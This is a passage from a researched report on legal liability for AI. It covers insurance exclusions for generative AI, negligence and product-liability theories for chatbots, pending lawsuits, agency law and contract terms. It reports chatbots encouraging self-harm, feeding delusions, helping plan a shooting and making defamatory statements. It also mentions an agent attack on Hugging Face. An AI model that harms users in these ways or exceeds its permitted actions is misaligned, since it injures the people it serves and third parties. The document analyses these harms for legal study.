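- Connecticut, which adopted the bulletin in 2024, has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reports that insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions.

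Most of this still consists of questions and proposals. Policyholders can also sue, as patients have done over software that health insurers use to deny care.

### What a general liability policy covers

Most businesses that deal with the public buy commercial general liability insurance. If an outsider sues over an injury that the policy could cover, the insurer hires and pays the lawyers, even if the accusation turns out to be false. It also pays any settlement or judgment up to a limit, often $1 million per accident for a small business.

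The standard policy has two main parts. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, such as a customer's broken wrist or a flooded flat. Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", a list of wrongs that includes libel, invasion of privacy and infringing copyright in an advertisement. Neither part generally covers a customer's purely financial loss.

Companies buy separate policies for other kinds of claims. Errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes in professional or technical services, directors and officers insurance covers claims against a company's managers, and employment practices insurance covers claims such as discrimination.

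Until recently, few of these policies mentioned AI, so they probably covered harm from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover. According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, insurers are replacing it with explicit terms that more often narrow cover than grant it.

### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy wording that much of the US industry uses. In 2025 it published three optional exclusion endorsements on generative AI for general liability insurance, for use from January 2026. (An exclusion endorsement is a page added to a policy that removes a type of loss from cover.)

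| Endorsement | Policy it changes | What it removes, if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations policy | Bodily injury and property damage |

Products and completed operations cover is for harm that a company's goods or finished work cause after it hands them over. An ordinary general liability policy usually includes this cover, but some companies buy it separately. CG 35 08 changes only the separate policy, so a builder with an ordinary policy would lose the cover through CG 40 47 instead.

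All three endorsements define generative AI the same way. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines it as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video or code. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article in a Big I publication for insurance agents, reports Verisk's statement that it based this definition on those of government sources and the NAIC. But the NAIC's definition covers only systems whose output resembles existing content without copying it, and does not mention "responses". Under ISO's broader wording, an insurer could argue that a credit-scoring model is generative because it learns from data and responds to an application with a number.

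ISO does not mention agentic AI, but its definition requires only that the system be able to create content. If an agent built on a language model orders the wrong chemical for a factory, the exclusion could apply even though the harm came from the order and not from anything the agent wrote.

The endorsements can also apply to AI used by someone other than the insured business. If a supplier uses generative AI to design a shelf bracket and the bracket fails in a shop that bought it, the shop's insurer might cite the exclusion.

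The reach of these exclusions will depend heavily on how courts read the words "arising out of". Courts in many states take them to require only a loose causal connection, but also tend to read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. A presenter quoted in Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* said the result could be "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". That overstates the exclusion's reach when the AI's work had nothing to do with the injury. If a builder used a chatbot to estimate the cost of a staircase and someone later falls because a tread made of bad timber breaks, the estimate did not cause the fall. The builder would have a weaker case for coverage if the chatbot had chosen the timber.

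In its analysis of the forms, PropertyCasualty360 describes the endorsements as clarifying that general liability insurance was never meant to cover this exposure. It also says that adding them will generally reduce cover, because the old policies did not specifically exclude the exposure. Policyholders with older policies will probably cite the second point.

### Broader exclusions from individual insurers

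Some insurers have written their own exclusions. In 2025, Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says it also applies to a company's internal AI policies and its failure to notice that third-party content came from AI, so a company could lose cover over AI it never chose to use.

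Definitions of AI in these exclusions vary widely. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* describes one insurer that defines AI as any machine-based system that generates predictions, content or decisions from input data, a definition that covers software businesses have used for years. Other insurers exclude only generative AI and name products such as ChatGPT and Bard. These lists date quickly. Google renamed Bard in 2024, for example.

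Fenwick finds language like Berkley's spreading to employment practices insurance. An employer could then have to pay for its own defence against a claim that its hiring software is biased, even though its insurer would defend the same claim about a human recruiter. Cyber insurance has changed least, because insurers still tend to treat AI-assisted fraud and data breaches as ordinary cyber risks, but it was not designed to cover bad advice from a chatbot.

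### Filing, approval and use

State regulators have some control over these exclusions. Licensed, or "admitted", insurers generally have to file their policy forms with the state. Some states must approve a form before an insurer can use it, while others let the insurer use it first and may object later. Regulators can reject wording that is misleading or conflicts with state law. "Surplus lines" insurers, which sell cover that is hard to find from admitted insurers, mostly do not have to file their forms.

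Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors that may benefit from interest in the subject, has the best available count of generative AI exclusions. It found 4,078 state-level records of them up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one.

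These figures measure permission to use the forms more than actual use. An insurer that files the same form in forty states creates forty records, and an insurer with a form in force may still leave it off most of its policies. The count also misses most surplus lines insurers, some of which adopted AI exclusions before ISO's exclusions were available.

In July 2026 Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells dedicated AI cover and stood to benefit from their adoption, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of adoption, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Competition could slow adoption, since a business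 that uses AI every day may choose a more expensive insurer over one that excludes AI.

### A chatbot that injures a customer

Suppose a hardware shop adds a chatbot to its website, built on a vendor's language model. A customer who has bought bleach and a limescale remover asks whether she can use them together. The chatbot tells her she can, and the fumes damage her lungs. She sues the shop for $400,000, and defending the claim costs the shop another $100,000.

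| The shop's insurance | Who probably pays | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General liability with no AI endorsement | The insurer | She claims for bodily injury, and the policy does not mention AI |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | The shop | The injury arose out of generative AI |
| General liability with CG 40 48 | The insurer | This endorsement leaves bodily injury cover alone |
| Separate products policy with CG 35 08 | The shop | Products cover normally includes bad instructions for goods sold, but the endorsement removes injuries from generative AI |
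| Dedicated AI policy such as Testudo's | The AI insurer | It covers injuries from relying on AI output |

If the chatbot had instead falsely told customers that a rival's paint was toxic, the rival's claim would come under Coverage B, and both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 would exclude it. If it had recommended the wrong sealant and a landlord had lost rent while redoing the job, general liability insurance might not have paid even before the endorsements existed. Testudo's policy covers some financial losses of this kind.

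Fenwick points out that cover often also depends on how claimants frame their allegations. If the customer alleges only that the shop failed to warn her that the two products react, the insurer may have to start defending the case even if the policy includes CG 40 47, because the duty to defend usually depends on the allegations. Her lawyer would prefer a defendant with insurance, and so has a reason not to mention the chatbot. If many lawyers leave AI out of their claims, court records will understate how often it contributes to injuries.

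Dedicated policies also have gaps. Testudo's is a "claims-made" policy, which covers only claims made while it is in force. If the shop cancels the policy before the customer sues, the shop may have no cover, whereas most general liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy period even if the lawsuit comes later. When Armilla launched its AI policy through the Lloyd's insurance market in 2025, the policy paid only if the AI performed worse than the insurer had expected at the outset, so a single mistake was not enough. It might not cover a chatbot that had always given dangerous advice once in ten thousand answers.

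Some businesses may be unable to replace the cover that the exclusions remove. Trades Coverage found no stand-alone policy from an admitted insurer that would restore it for contractors. Rosanes contrasts this with cyber risk, where businesses could already buy separate cover when ISO addressed the risk in the standard general liability policy.

### Why insurers want to exclude AI

Insurers often cite the growth in AI-related lawsuits. The broker Gallagher found that these lawsuits increased by 978% from 2021 to 2025, and by 137% from 2024 to 2025.

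Such counts are weak evidence about general liability insurance. In Gallagher's study, 11.9% of the cases were about patents, which the standard policy does not cover, and 11.2% were about copyright, which it covers only in advertising. Another 10.2% were "personal injury" claims, which in this study means harms such as privacy violations. Growth in these categories does little to predict how often a chatbot will physically hurt someone, and a count of lawsuits does not measure their cost. Totals also depend on which cases are included. Big I counted only "at least 11" major generative AI lawsuits under way in the US.

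A better reason is that many AI losses could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops like the one above, each with a 1-in-500 chance of a $500,000 claim in any year. The insurer expects two claims a year, totaling $1 million. If the claims are independent, it will get six or more in only about one year in sixty, so it can charge each shop a little over $1,000 and keep a modest reserve.

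But the shops may all use the same language model. If the developer releases an update that makes the model give wrong answers about bleach, and a customer is hurt at each of 200 shops, the insurer owes $100 million. Years of few claims would not have warned the insurer. Fenwick lists the potential for large-scale harm among insurers' reasons for retreating, along with the opacity of AI systems and the difficulty of modelling losses. The risk of large-scale harm is at least as good a reason to cap total payouts or charge higher premiums as to exclude AI completely, and it is greater for popular chatbots than for a system that one company built for itself.

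### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that does cover AI has a reason to make it safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers can act as private regulators, sometimes better than the government. Insurers pay for accidents, learn from thousands of claims, and compete for customers. They can charge careful customers less, leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect, advise, or make cover conditional on precautions.

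An insurer could use a discount to encourage the hardware shop to test its chatbot. Suppose a yearly test costs $200 and cuts the yearly chance of the $500,000 claim from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The test saves an average of $500 a year, which is more than it costs. But a fully insured shop has little financial reason to pay for it, because the saving goes to the insurer. If the insurer offers a $300 discount to shops that run the test, the shop gains $100 and the insurer gains $200.

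In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz, also law professors, doubted that insurers do this nearly as often as the theory suggests. If an insurer pays for research into which precautions work, its rivals may copy the results. Customers can leave when the policy ends, and a competitor then benefits from the first insurer's advice. Checking is also expensive. If sending an engineer to verify the shop's test costs $1,500 and the precaution saves $500, the insurer loses money. Raising the premium or excluding the risk is often easier.

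The AI policies on sale so far mostly support Abraham and Schwarcz's argument. Testudo promised that its policy would not involve invasive, time-consuming audits. It offers brokers reports on their clients' exposure and tracks AI litigation. These services could alert a business to a danger but do not require it to test or change anything. The $1,500 visit illustrates why this is a sensible way to sell to small businesses.

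Testing at the developer would make more economic sense, because one correction there could protect customers at thousands of shops. But Testudo said before its launch that it would not yet insure generative AI developers, or vendors that customise their models, because technology errors and omissions policies already cover them. Fenwick reports that some insurers are now declining to cover AI output under those policies too. Insurers that decline this cover have less reason to ask a developer how it tests its models.

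There is some evidence on the other side. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, has advertised cover of up to $50 million, linked to its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires independent testing. This is close to what Ben-Shahar and Logue describe, since a vendor has to show test results to get the certificate and can then use it to win customers. However, the standard's usefulness depends on its tests, and the company has some reason not to make them too hard because it earns money from certified customers. The $50 million limit is also small compared with the damage a widely used model could do.

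Cyber insurance suggests that insurers can become stricter after they lose money. When ransomware losses rose around 2020, many began to require multi-factor authentication, a second check on a user's identity at login. By then they had sold cyber cover for about two decades and knew of a cheap precaution that worked for most customers. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for a language model, whose behaviour depends on the developer's training as well as the deployer's instructions.

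An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to care whether the AI is safe, but the exclusion may make some deployers more careful. The uninsured hardware shop keeps the full $500 benefit of the test, so it has more reason to pay for the test than a shop with full cover and a flat premium. The same is true of large companies that cover AI losses through a "captive", an insurer they own. This incentive is weaker for a business too poor to pay the damages, and the injured customer may then get nothing. Insurers that exclude AI also collect fewer claims, which will make it harder for them to judge later which chatbots are safe enough to justify a discount.

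## Negligence, product liability and contracts

A liability policy pays only if the insured business owes somebody damages. In the United States, whether it does depends mainly on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which state courts have largely made case by case. Contracts between the companies involved then determine which of them bears the cost. The carve-outs in banking, medicine and employment leave this law in place.

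There is still little law specific to chatbots. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court dockets up to 25 October 2026 and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Most rulings so far are on early motions, so they decide which legal theories are possible without resolving the facts of the cases.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

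A duty of care is usually easy to establish when a company's own conduct foreseeably injures someone. The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, a user of the companion chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the defendants owed a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on the ruling, Goldman expected the defendants to contest the duty again once there was evidence.

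Duty is harder to show when a user hurts someone else. US law generally does not require people to protect strangers from a third person, but in *Tarasoff* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Families of people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 want a comparable duty for OpenAI. Michigan Public (2026) reports their claim that the company failed to alert the authorities about the shooter, whose account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". Later suits also allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account, but OpenAI disputes this (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). A duty based only on what a company actually knows would be awkward, because a developer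 that never looked for threats would owe less than one that did.

To decide whether a defendant breached its duty of care, US courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Suppose a chatbot contributes to four serious injuries a year, each with losses of $5 million, and a monitoring team costing $3 million a year would prevent two of them. The team would prevent $10 million in losses a year, so a careful developer would hire it.

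The probability of harm, P, is hard to estimate for a trained model because nobody can work out from its code how often it will give a dangerous answer. The estimate has to come from testing, and a developer that tested very little may have honestly believed that the risk was low. Courts do not excuse ignorance that a careful company would have corrected, but the claimant needs an expert to show which tests were reasonable and what they would have found.

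The carve-outs affect which official guidance a claimant can use as evidence of sound practice. A claimant suing over a bank's regression-based scoring model can offer the agencies' April 2026 guidance. That guidance excludes agentic AI, so if the bank's AI loan agent caused the loss, the claimant has to rely on other sources, such as the OCC's examiner framework or the voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

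Causation requires proof that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. Chatbot logs often preserve the exact words used, a kind of evidence that most accidents don't leave. But the same model can answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may have retired the version involved. If experts agree that better training would have produced a safe answer in 40% of such conversations, the harm would probably have happened anyway, so a claimant normally recovers nothing, whereas a claimant recovers in full if the figure is 60%.

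It is also hard to tie a harm to one output if the alleged cause is a long conversation. In one case from October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed her schedule for coming off the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A neurologist can compare that schedule with a safe one. In another case from that month, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, blames philosophical conversations about whether a good person is bound to suffer. He told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). No single sentence about Greek ethics would be negligent. The family probably has a better claim over its allegation that when Mathias later disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot neither ended the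 conversation nor alerted anyone.

The last element, damage, rules out negligence claims over many AI errors. Negligence law covers bodily injury and property damage but generally not purely financial loss, so a company that loses money on an AI agent's bad forecast usually needs a claim in contract or misrepresentation. Courts also limit claims for emotional harm without physical injury. According to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused them psychosis. This limit could be an obstacle for them, although a diagnosed illness is easier to sue over than distress.

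### Whether a chatbot is a product

Claimants want a chatbot to count as a product because strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, defines a product as tangible personal property, plus other things that people distribute and use in much the same way. Courts have long held that information is not a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be one. A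 chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom gives the user wrong information, as the book did, but it is also software.

In *Garcia*, Conway treated the app as a product as far as the claims concerned defects in it, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not as far as they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A claimant can therefore bring in the conversations indirectly, by blaming the design that allowed them.

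Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that app design is expression, and that nobody can discuss the defects in an app without discussing what it does. The objection is particularly strong for language models. A developer that trains a chatbot to agree with its users has made a design decision, but the evidence of it is in the chatbot's words. Missing age checks are much easier to separate from speech, which may be why they featured in the ruling.

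California, where most of the OpenAI cases are, has not settled the question either. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim proceed. Her ruling does not bind the San Francisco judge handling the ChatGPT cases. If he agrees with it, the families will have to prove carelessness.

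Product liability can also extend to component makers, but normally only if the component itself is defective or they substantially participate in integrating it into the product. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because Character.AI's underlying model began at Google, which allegedly took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Goldman worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they build. That reads a good deal into the ruling, since a developer that merely sells access to a model does much less than Google allegedly did.

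### Safer designs and missing warnings

If a chatbot is a product, the claimant still has to show a defect. The category of manufacturing defect, in which one unit differs from the intended design, doesn't suit chatbots well because every user gets the same model. The cases are mostly about defective design and inadequate warnings.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, rely on this test in *Raine v. OpenAI*, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. The test suits cases where a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, since no parent expects that. It is less helpful for subtler failures, because people disagree about how accurate or cautious a chatbot should be, and their expectations change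 with each new model.

Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. Many states require the claimant to identify that alternative. California lets claimants use either test. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

A claimant suing over a car can point to a stronger fuel tank as a safer design. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and a change that fixes one answer may make others worse, so the alternative designs in chatbot cases are often additions around the model, such as age checks, output filters or a rule that ends certain conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted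 material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

The comparison helps show that the company could intervene, but recognising a song lyric is easier than recognising a person in danger. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,100 for each correct one. That would be a serious problem if each alarm sent police to someone's home, but a minor one if it only displayed a helpline number. The safer design therefore has to specify what happens after an alarm as well as how to detect danger. Detection may not have been the problem in Raine's case, because the complaint alleges that OpenAI's own system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

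A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. The claimant has to show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers, and Conway accepted that at the pleading stage. Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning in it.

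A developer's knowledge of the risks can differ from case to case. A federal suit against OpenAI concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Judge Richard Seeborg observed that a developer may know different things about harm to others than about self-harm. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would do little to warn of either kind of harm. Developers have also largely stopped attaching disclaimers to medical answers, which could help claimants in cases like the epilepsy suit.

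### The main defences

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a victim of a false post usually cannot sue the platform that carried it. But a chatbot composes its own answers, and the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, but OpenAI raised it as one of its defences in *Raine*. The defence is more plausible if a chatbot mainly quotes a website than if it writes a new answer, but courts have hardly tested it.

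The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Moen reports that Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech but would not hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman finds this plainly wrong because strings of words are speech no matter who produced them. The free speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the case settled before any court had answered the question on a full record.

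Goldman is probably right that the output is speech, but that would not decide most of these cases. People win damages for defamation, which is also speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher of a manual for contract killers from a claim that it had aided a murder. The publisher had conceded, for that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and a chatbot developer is unlikely to concede that. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of a man who died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University is making a related argument. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

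Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring them online. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in June 2025, a month after the *Garcia* ruling, when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. Companion chatbots are a different case, but the First Amendment no longer rules out every online age-check requirement.

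Misuse is a defence if the maker could not have foreseen it. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms required parental consent for minors and prohibited use for self-harm. It also said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. That advice is relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The terms are less persuasive, because a company that scans messages for signs of self-harm has foreseen that some users will talk about it.

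Defendants can also argue that a person's own decision broke the causal chain between the chatbot and the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as such a break, with exceptions, such as when the defendant's conduct caused the mental state that led to it. A third person's crime is more likely to break the chain if nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A 2025 California statute prevents developers and deployers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still blame a person.

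### Where the lawsuits stand

The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and Garcia dismissed her case on 15 October. Three other family suits against the company ended the same month. The terms are not public. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had faced revenue problems as well as lawsuits before it filed. A future claimant against a similar start-up might win a judgment that the start-up cannot pay, which is one reason the theory against Google mattered.

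Most of the cases against OpenAI are now before a single judge, who can decide for all of them whether ChatGPT is a product. A California court coordinated twelve of them, including *Raine*, in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases share questions of law and fact arising from the GPT-4o model, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The group had grown to 33 by 1 December, Focal News reports. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four private suits filed in San Francisco on one day in October, alongside eight by state attorneys general.

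| Case | What the claimant alleges | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A companion chatbot caused a boy's suicide | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled |
| *Raine* and the other coordinated California cases | ChatGPT contributed to suicides, delusions and other harm | Pending, with no finding of liability |
| Soelberg (federal case) | ChatGPT fed the delusions behind a killing and a suicide | Judge refused in April 2026 to pause the case |
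| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI failed to report a future mass shooter | OpenAI moved to dismiss in September 2026 |
| Florida State University | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan | OpenAI moved to dismiss; the widow has opposed it |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Google's AI made false statements about an activist | Google lost its motion to dismiss in July 2026 |

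Several of these rulings are narrower than they sound. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Seeborg let the Soelberg case proceed, but he decided only that it need not wait for a similar case in state court. In *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, Weichel (2026) counts dozens of motions from OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. Granting them could end many of the suits before any evidence comes out.

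The two defamation cases suggest that a plaintiff needs more than false output to win. In *Walters*, the journalist who received the false statement did not believe it, ChatGPT had warned about errors, and Walters could not show negligence or loss. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google must now defend the other case, brought by the activist Robby Starbuck, who still has to prove his claims.

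Courts can also act before anyone suffers further harm, which can protect a plaintiff more directly than damages. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. Within days, a California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May.

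### When a company answers for its chatbot or agent

The best-known case on what a deployer's chatbot tells customers is a small Canadian one. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not allow claims after travel, and a page linked from the chatbot's answer included this rule. Air Canada refused the refund.

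In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The decision does not bind other courts, but the principle that a company is responsible for what its website says is hard to dispute, and it did not depend on how the chatbot worked.

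*Moffatt* did not treat the chatbot as the airline's agent in the legal sense. A legal agent is a person who acts for another, under the other's control and with the consent of both. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law takes the view that a computer program cannot be an agent because it is not a person. The program is a tool, and its user is responsible for using it. In *Mobley*, the alleged agent was the company Workday, not its software.

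This rarely matters for contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed what it did. A business whose purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100 is probably bound by the order, unless the seller knew or should have known it was a mistake. The same exception protects sellers. In 2023 a user persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and no reasonable buyer would have thought the dealer meant it.

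In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs trade. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one program sold at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software, found no awareness of a mistake, and upheld the trades. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much less helpful for a language model that chooses its own price, since the developer never considered the trade and the deployer may have typed only "get a good deal".

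The tool theory leaves a gap in tort law. If a bank clerk carelessly sends a customer's records to a stranger, the bank is liable even if it trained and supervised the clerk well, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. If an AI agent sends the records, there is no negligent employee, so the customer has to prove that the bank itself was careless, for example by giving the agent access it did not need. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should judge AI by objective standards of conduct, much as principals answer for human agents, so that a company could not escape liability by delegating work to software that has no intentions.

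Their proposal would make the bank equally liable whether an agent or a clerk did the work. Without it, a careful deployer may owe less for an agent's mistake than for a clerk's, which gives it a reason to replace the clerk. The difference is smaller if a contract or a privacy statute already makes the bank responsible for the records. It matters more for third parties, such as a company whose systems are damaged by someone else's agent. Bernard and Hendrix report that the recent state suits cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

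### How contracts move the loss

Contracts allocate liability for AI mainly through four kinds of term. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. An indemnity obliges one party to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other. Usage terms prohibit risky uses, which gives the developer a defence if a customer ignores them. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and often bans group claims.

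OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater, and required arbitration unless the user opted out. Business contracts often cap liability at a year's fees. Many developers promise to indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but ask them to cover claims that arise from the customers' own applications.

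These terms bind only people who agreed to them, so they do not bind a stranger whom an agent injures. US courts also generally do not let the seller of a new product disclaim liability for injuring someone. Minors can often cancel their contracts, but a mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to use the terms her son accepted as a teenager to force her family's claim into arbitration and limit its liability to $100. Companies that are not parties to the terms have more difficulty enforcing them. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft could not force ChatGPT users to arbitrate their claims against it.

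The hardware shop from the previous section shows how these terms combine. A customer won $400,000 after the shop's chatbot told her she could use bleach and limescale remover together. Suppose the shop pays the developer $2,400 a year, a jury puts 70% of the fault on the shop and 30% on the developer, and each company she sues spends $100,000 on lawyers.

| Situation | Shop pays | Developer pays |
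|---|---|---|
| She sues both, and no contract term applies | $380,000 | $220,000 |
| She sues both, and the shop has promised to indemnify the developer | $600,000 | Nothing |
| She sues only the shop, which pays in full and seeks the developer's share, subject to a cap of one year's fees | $497,600 | $2,400 |

In the last row, the cap saves the developer $117,600, since its 30% share would have been $120,000. State laws differ on whether the shop would have to pay in full, and a court might not apply the cap or the indemnity if the developer had been grossly negligent. But in an ordinary case, the developer can end up paying less than 1% of the loss its model's answer caused.

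The shop may be unable to pay. If its policy contains the CG 40 47 endorsement, it has no insurance for this claim, and $600,000 would bankrupt many small retailers. The shop's promise to indemnify the developer would then be worth very little, so the developer would bear its own share, and the customer might never collect the shop's share. The shop probably clicked to accept the developer's standard terms, whereas a large hospital or bank can bargain for a higher cap or for an indemnity that covers wrong advice.

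### The EU's product liability directive and the withdrawn AI directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI, as a product. US courts have not yet settled whether software is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. A chatbot launched in 2025 could come under the new rules if its developer later modifies it substantially. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

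Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A developer remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls. It can usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence.

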